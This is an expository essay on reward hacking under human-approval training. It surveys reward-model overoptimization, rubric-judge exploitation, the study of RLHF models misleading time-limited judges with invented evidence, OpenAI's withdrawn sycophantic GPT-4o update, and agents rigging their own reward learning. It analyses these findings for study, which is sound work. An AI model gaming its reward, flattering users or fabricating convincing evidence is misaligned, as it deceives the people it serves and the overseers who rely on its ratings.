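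*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar two-point example and explains such errors by treating the reward as a mixture, r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true acceptability and s is a feature that went with acceptable answers in the preference data but doesn't make an answer acceptable. If α is 0.25 and B has s = 1, its predicted approval is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Length is one such feature. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edited version was shorter, human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time, but their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

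A reward model can be accurate on nearly every answer and still lead an optimiser to B. Suppose a chatbot could give 1,000 answers, and the reward model's predictions are within 0.02 of the truth for all of them except B. A random check of 50 answers would probably miss the error. If the optimiser draws 16 answers at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction, B is among the 16 only 1.6% of the time. If it compares all 1,000 and no other prediction reaches 0.85, it picks B every time.

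### A definition that needs two rewards

Machine learning researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as its first formal definition. A policy π is a way of choosing actions, such as answers, and J(π) is the average reward it earns. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

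J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

If π always gives answer A and π′ always gives B, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward from 0.68 to 0.85 but lowers the true reward from 0.70 to 0.40, so the pair is hackable. This definition is stricter than the causal one because it requires the true reward to fall. Moving from A to an answer with the same approval, 0.70, and a predicted approval of 0.80 is gaming in the causal sense, but it doesn't make the pair hackable.

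If the two rewards are the same, no pair of policies can meet this definition, so nobody can game a score that is its own target. Skalse and colleagues note that two rewards that rank all policies in the same order are unhackable, and set the case aside as fairly uninteresting. If a developer declared the reward model's own score to be the target, replacing A with B would be an improvement of 0.17, even though 60 in 100 raters would prefer the reference answer.

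Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. Hardly any pair of rewards meets this condition. A reward model can be hackable even if it ranks individual answers correctly. Suppose three answers have approval of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and predicted approval of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.90. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets 0.50 in approval and 0.80 in predicted approval. A policy that tosses a coin between the other two averages 0.55 in both. Switching from the coin toss to the middle answer therefore raises predicted approval but lowers actual approval.

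Hackability means only that some change could raise the proxy and lower the true reward. A developer can't infer from it whether training will make that change, or how much approval would be lost if it did.

### What happened when people checked

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising models against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty on divergence than the last, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with further optimisation, labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Of the three early experiments described here, this one provides the most direct evidence because people judged the optimised summaries, but it covered only one task and a reward model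 that the researchers later replaced.

Bai and colleagues split their human preference comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a chatbot against only one of them. The chatbot's scores from the two reward models rose together for about 150,000 training samples, and then the score from the one used in training rose above the other. The second reward model also only predicted what people would say, but it made different errors.

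Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people altogether. A reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the gold model, supplied the preferences, and they fitted smaller reward models to predict them. For the method that generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, they found that the gold score follows

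gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The gold score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and at α/β it is back where it started. They settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall. If the predicted score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then answers predicted to be two points above the mean have gold scores that average one point above it. Choosing answers with higher predicted scores would still raise the gold score, by half as much as predicted. So Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise had a different distribution or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

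Gao and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence about people, because no person judged the optimised answers. It is better evidence for the point about constituted targets. They defined the true reward as whatever score the gold model gave, so within the experiment the gold model could not be wrong. Optimisation still raised the predicted score while lowering the gold model's score.

### More data and larger models

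The gold standard in Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, is again a model, now with 70 billion parameters. They asked how much improvement a given number of human-style comparisons can support, and proved an upper limit for a simplified case:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the allowed KL divergence, σ is how much answers vary in true reward, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In this simplified case, comparisons give no information about answers outside the data, so the optimiser can do no better than pick the best of the at most 2M answers in the data. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, so with p = 1 and no tight limit on divergence, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about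 38%.

Real reward models can generalise from one answer to similar ones, although the proof assumes they can't. Even so, a formula of this shape closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of up to four billion parameters. More preference data therefore lets developers optimise further before approval falls, but with steeply diminishing returns.

Current reward models also make many mistakes before anyone optimises against them. On a test of human preferences, nine of the reward models that *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares picked the preferred answer 59.5% to 63.5% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. People disagree with one another, so even a model that always predicted the majority's choice wouldn't score 100%.

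### Written rubrics and model judges

Many developers now replace the single score with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge which criteria an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. A panel of three stronger models then applied the same rubrics to its answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit but the whole panel rejected.

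| Training judge | Medical: new credits the panel rejected | Science: new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

The most common error was to credit an answer with meeting a two-part criterion when the answer contained only one part. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a study of the same problem, never interprets the size of the gap between a training judge and a stronger one, because a judge that is always a little harsh creates a gap without any hacking. A fixed bias can't make the gap grow during training, so the rise in scores under the weaker judge is more informative than their level.

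A good judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves things out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so longer answers scored well even as they accumulated false claims. Most of this training was improvement if the target is meeting the rubric, but the model gamed the rubric if the target is the panel's overall approval.

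The panel's approval may differ from people's, though. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 model judges on tasks in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much. Most of the difference disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), by contrast, a model that judged arguments on one topic agreed with the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time, and usually matched the other raters at least as well as an individual person did.

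Training can also raise both predicted and actual approval. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), people and four model judges compared answers from a model before and after training, without knowing which was which. Most of the model judges preferred the trained version on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%. For people, the figures were 50.7% and 8.7%. People saw more ties, but when they had a preference, they chose the trained version 85% of the time, compared with 83% for the model judges. The study was small. Its raters also weren't experts, but that matters less if the target is ordinary users' approval.

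## Can a model game the raters when their approval is the target?

A developer with enough money could have people, instead of a reward model, judge every answer a model gives in training. A reward model's mistakes in predicting approval would then no longer matter. If the developer also said that approval was all it wanted, the score and the target would be identical, and nothing the model did could count as gaming under the causal test. An answer that won raters over with an invented statistic would be as much of an improvement as one that did so with a real statistic.

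### Approval on reflection

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, has defended approval as a goal. In his design, which appears in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, an agent takes whichever action its human operator would consider best "upon reflection". If the agent plays chess, it makes the moves the operator would think good, which may not be the best ones, and it gets no credit for a move too clever for the operator to appreciate. Christiano accepts this limitation because he expects mistakes to do less damage than they would in an agent that pursues a goal of its own. For example, if the operator rates actions carelessly, the agent will probably just do mediocre work, and the operator can notice and take more care.

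Christiano requires that Hugh understand the situation and have a few hours to decide on his rating. He is wary of giving Hugh much longer, because thinking for a very long time might change Hugh's priorities. Arthur also needs a more capable overseer as it becomes more capable.

Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how much worse one action is than another. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give a detour 0.995 even when the bridge is sound, Arthur takes the detour.

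Even Christiano targets the rating Hugh would give under certain reference conditions, rather than Hugh's actual ratings. He notes that Hugh might approve of an action because he doesn't understand it, and that an agent looking for high ratings might find such actions. Giving Hugh a few hours to think may not prevent this. If Arthur compares enough proposals, it may find one whose description would persuade Hugh however carefully he read it.

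*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) criticises a cluster of views that includes the claim that an AI system serving one person should satisfy her preferences as fully as it can. The paper denies that preferences are basic, whether ontologically, epistemologically or normatively. If this is right, approval is at most evidence that an answer is good, and a rater could be wrong even if she were informed, unhurried and sober.

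The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Christiano offers approval as something to build an agent around, and he acknowledges that an action Hugh would approve of may not be the best one. The disagreement matters more when a developer must decide what to do about something that informed raters approve of but that still looks bad. The developer has no reason to object if approval on reflection is the whole target, but can look for other evidence if approval is itself evidence.

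### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared approval with correctness on two tasks with an answer key. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem, which counted as correct if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

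People then judged the model's answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) long, which most people need a quarter of an hour to read. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for being right, so they were trying to find the correct answer.

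| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

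The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.

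Training raised the rate at which raters approved the model's answers within three minutes by 6 to 9.4 points on the reading task. That is an improvement if the target is their approval, but nearly all of it was gaming if the target is correctness. The answer key also came from people, three to five of whom had judged each question without a time limit. The study therefore shows that approval from hurried judges can rise while approval from unhurried ones stays the same.

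Later work casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut most of each passage. For 86–88% of the questions, what remained wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. When neither the model being trained nor the reward model can determine the right answer, the trained model can learn little except how to sound right. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

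They then repeated only one of the three settings, general preferences, with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's scores rose with it. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the scores rose. In the programming task, they found that the process had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited program length, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to check.

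Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional, because real raters often lack the time or information to check an answer. That is true of many raters, but the paper doesn't mention the cuts and presents its training as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The original experiment is therefore good evidence that training can make a model more convincing to hurried judges, but weak evidence about how often developers' normal methods have this effect. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the answer key itself, it gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

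### An update that users liked

Most conversations with a chatbot have no answer key to check the replies against. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

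The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update because of the positive signals from users.

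The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. It now describes the release as "the wrong call", and has promised to hold back future models whose behaviour worries its testers, even when users' ratings look good.

### What flattering advice does to people

We can't tell from ratings alone whether the users who liked the update were wrong to like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how agreeable advice affects the people who receive it. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of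 the time.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns talking to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own, and the chatbot either affirmed what they had done or didn't.

In the third experiment, people who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. On a seven-point scale, they also felt 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. In letters to the other person, 50% of people in the agreeable condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the other condition.

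These results show that people prefer advice that makes them less willing to make amends, but they don't show how much of the difference came from flattery. The chatbots either approved or disapproved, so the critical chatbot may have caused part of the difference by making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, which used real conflicts, nobody heard the other side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The evidence that flattery misled people is stronger in the imagined disputes, where the forum had already found against the person.

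The agreeable replies mentioned the other person, and how that person might see things, less often than the critical ones did. A participant who felt more in the right after reading an agreeable reply may have rated it highly partly because it had persuaded her. Here the text being judged also changes the judge's state, whereas at the jam contest the entrant's wine did that, not the jam.

### Were ratings ever the target?

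OpenAI's withdrawal of the update can be read as showing that users' ratings were only ever evidence of whether the model met a separate standard. The company says it asks whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, as well as whether users like them. Before the update came out, it had published a Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, which discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. On this reading, the ratings were a poor guide to the existing standard, and the update failed that standard even while users were giving it a thumbs-up.

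A sceptic could reply that OpenAI only replaced one set of judges with another. It first sided with the users who tried the update and later with the testers who had doubted it. OpenAI says the testers relied partly on taste and on how the model felt to use. Even the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update included feedback from the much larger number of users who got it after release.

People made both decisions, as the sceptic says, but there was also a written rule, and a judge who applies a rule can be wrong in a way that a judge with only preferences can't. The rule was weak because OpenAI didn't act on it when it mattered. Hart thought that a standard for officials exists only while most of them accept and use it, and a company that releases whatever its users like, regardless of its rules, has made ratings its target in practice. If OpenAI keeps its promise to hold back models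 despite good ratings, that promise matters more for this question than the withdrawal does.

OpenAI could also have withdrawn the update while keeping approval as its target. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If the target is what users think after a month, a thumbs-up in the first minute is only a prediction of that, and can be wrong. That would explain the withdrawal without appeal to experts. The company would still have to specify whose approval it means. OpenAI says in its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people use ChatGPT every week and no single default can suit them all.

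The experiments by Cheng and colleagues weaken the sceptic's reply. A tester who dislikes flattery can now point out that it makes people less willing to apologise, an effect anyone can check whether or not they share her dislike. She still has to argue that people in the wrong ought to apologise. Most users would probably agree with her about other people's disputes, but they may forget this when they rate advice about their own.

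### Learning a goal without steering it

Waiting for users' later approval creates a new difficulty, because an assistant can change what people approve of. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) tried to explain what is wrong with this without assuming that anyone knows the right goal. They studied agents that learn their goal while already acting on what they have learned so far, and that may therefore have a reason to influence what they learn.

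In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Succeeding as a banker is easier, so it brings a reward of 10, while succeeding as a doctor brings 1. Whether the child can influence which goal it adopts depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Kind of learning |
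|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, but the child doesn't know what | Banker or doctor, with equal chances | The same answer the mother would give | Uninfluenceable |
| Each might say either, independently and with equal chances | Banker or doctor, with equal chances | Banker or doctor, with equal chances, but perhaps not what the mother would say | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

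Learning is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the goal and the agent can only discover them. In the first row, the parents' shared opinion is such a fact. Learning is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the goal it should expect to end up with, averaged over everything it doesn't know. The second row meets this condition because the child's chance of becoming a banker is one half whichever parent it asks. But if the mother would in fact say banker and the father would say doctor, the child's choice of parent decides its career, so the parents' opinions don't determine the goal by themselves.

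In the last row, the child isn't really learning anything, since it can pick a goal by picking a parent. It may even give up some reward to do so. Suppose asking the mother requires a phone call that lowers the child's reward by 2. The child makes the call, because 10 − 2 = 8 is better than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Yet the call is a waste by the standards of either career. A child who was going to be a banker anyway would get 10 without the call and 8 with it, and one who was going to be a doctor would get 1 without it and −1 with it. So we can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing which career is right.

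An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is a one in two chance that its reward will depend on white winning, so the learning process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

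An assistant that flatters its users into giving higher ratings is like the child in the last row. We could make its learning uninfluenceable by fixing its goal to something it can't affect, such as what the same users would have said before talking to it. Armstrong and colleagues propose such a counterfactual method for any learning process. But a goal can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. If the first letter of the mother's name determined the child's career, the child couldn't influence the result but would also have no reason to care about it.

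Fixing the goal in advance also assumes that people already have an opinion to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system. If so, we can't tell whether a system respects users or has shaped what they want just by checking that it satisfies the preferences they express. Someone who has never thought about whether to forgive her sister may have no earlier view for an assistant to learn.

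*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) adds a variable, θ, to the standard mathematical model of an agent whose actions change the world and earn rewards. θ stands for the person's current standards, which the agent's actions can affect, so the same event can earn one reward under the standards she has now and another under those she will have later. The paper compares eight natural ways of turning this into an objective and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

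An example (not theirs) shows why doing better is hard. Joan loves jazz, but her music service has little of it. The service can play her the little jazz it has, or it can gradually turn her into a fan of pop, which it has plenty of.

| What the service does | Joan's rating as a jazz fan | Joan's rating as a pop fan |
|---|---|---|
| Plays jazz | 6 | 3 |
| Turns her into a pop fan and plays pop | 2 | 9 |

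If the service aims for the highest rating Joan will actually give, it converts her, because she would then give a 9 instead of a 6. Judging both options by her later tastes also favours conversion, by 9 to 3. Judging by her original tastes favours leaving her alone, by 6 to 2, but the same rule would stop a tutor from teaching a boy who hates books to enjoy them. The service could instead require any change to be an improvement by both sets of tastes. It would then leave Joan alone, but under the same rule the tutor would have to leave the boy alone too, if he would rather be playing outside. To allow the tutoring but not the conversion, we have to explain why one change is good for the person and the other isn't, which the ratings don't show.

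### What would the same raters say under better conditions?

A developer who wants to keep approval as the target can still ask whether the same raters would approve of an answer if they had more time, knew the relevant facts, or knew how training had selected it. This makes approval under these reference conditions the target and the approval they actually give the score.

Suppose training raises quick approval from 60% to 72%. The developer gives a random half of the raters an hour and a list of relevant facts, and training raises their careful approval from 58% to 66%. Careful approval is the target, so 8 of the 12 points are improvement. The other 4 are gaming, which widens the gap between quick and careful approval from 2 points to 6. If careful approval had stayed at 58%, all 12 points would have been gaming.

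For code, such a test mostly helps people discover facts that don't depend on their opinion. In one case that Wen and colleagues describe, a program from the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the answer key. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the answer key's tests but failed when the judge first tried it. With another hour, the judge would probably have found the faults in the trained model's program. It would also have helped to know that the model had earned its reward by passing two simple tests, because the judge would then have tried more difficult ones. Even unhurried judges can approve a program with a bug, though, and it will still crash. Their approval does more to determine whether code is easy to read, because readability is partly a matter of how programmers respond to it.

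For advice, the facts probably matter more than the time. Someone who has quarrelled with her brother could rate the advice again after reading his account. If she now thinks it was bad, her earlier approval depended on what the advice left out. Telling her only that a machine wrote it would probably help less. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated the same reply lower when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Telling them that a company had trained the model on users' thumbs-ups would be different, since it might lead them to ask what a less agreeable adviser would have said.

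More time can also make the test worse. Suppose she follows the advice, stops speaking to her brother, and a year later is glad she did. She may have learned that she is better off without him, or she may have become someone who no longer minds losing him. Asking similar people who never took the advice would avoid this problem, but they wouldn't be the same raters. If she has read her brother's account, thought it over and still doesn't want to apologise, the test can't show that she is wrong, and we would have to argue with her about what she owes him.

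The test can detect the least when the output is a poem. A reader who loves a poem at first may find it empty on the tenth reading, or may learn that its best line came from someone else. If the target is lasting or informed approval, her first rating was too high. But suppose she learns that a model wrote a thousand poems and kept the one most likely to make her cry. Unlike the programmer, she has no hidden fault to look for. She might feel manipulated and lower her rating, or she might say that the poem was supposed to move her. The developer can measure how many readers react each way, but it has to decide for itself whether the reference conditions should include knowing how the poem was chosen.
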